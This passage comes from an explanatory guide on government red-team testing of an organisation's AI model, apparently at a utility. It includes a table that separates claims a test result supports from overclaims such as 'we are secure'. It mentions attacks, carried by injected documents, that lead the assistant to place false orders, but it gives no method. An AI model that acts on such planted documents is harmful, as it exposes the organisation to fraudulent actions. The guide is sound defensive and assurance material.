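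This is a good reason to test, because an organisation that avoided testing would still have the flaws, and its staff might trust the assistant anyway. But a test result can give false assurance, so it should be described carefully. The utility can reduce that risk by telling employees which attacks worked, what the testers left out and which checks employees still have to make. It could also keep sending occasional false drafts to the people who approve orders, so that a good test result doesn't make them careless.

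### What an organisation can claim after a government test

| Claim | Does the result support it? | A more accurate statement |
|---|---|---|
| "This flaw is fixed" | Yes, if testers repeated and varied the attack after the repair and the harmful action no longer occurred. For learned behaviour, the evidence may show only a lower success rate. | "In the version tested on this date, the software blocked the false order in every retest." |
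| "We found no successful attacks" | Yes, as a description of the test. It doesn't rule out other attacks. | "None of 300 attempts, using 60 different documents, succeeded within the agreed scope." |
| "We are more secure than before" | Yes for the tested routes, if testers used comparable attacks before and after the repairs and the difference is too large to be chance. | "The repairs closed two routes and made a third harder to use." |
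| "We are secure" | No. The testers had limited time and scope, and future attackers can adapt. | "We repaired the serious weaknesses the testers found, and these risks remain." |
| "The system is safe" | No. An attack test leaves out most ordinary errors and the ways people rely on the answers. | "We tested security, and we check dosing answers and incidents separately." |
| "The government approved it" | No. A test on request is neither a certificate nor permission to use the system. | "A government team tested this installation at our request and gave us recommendations." |
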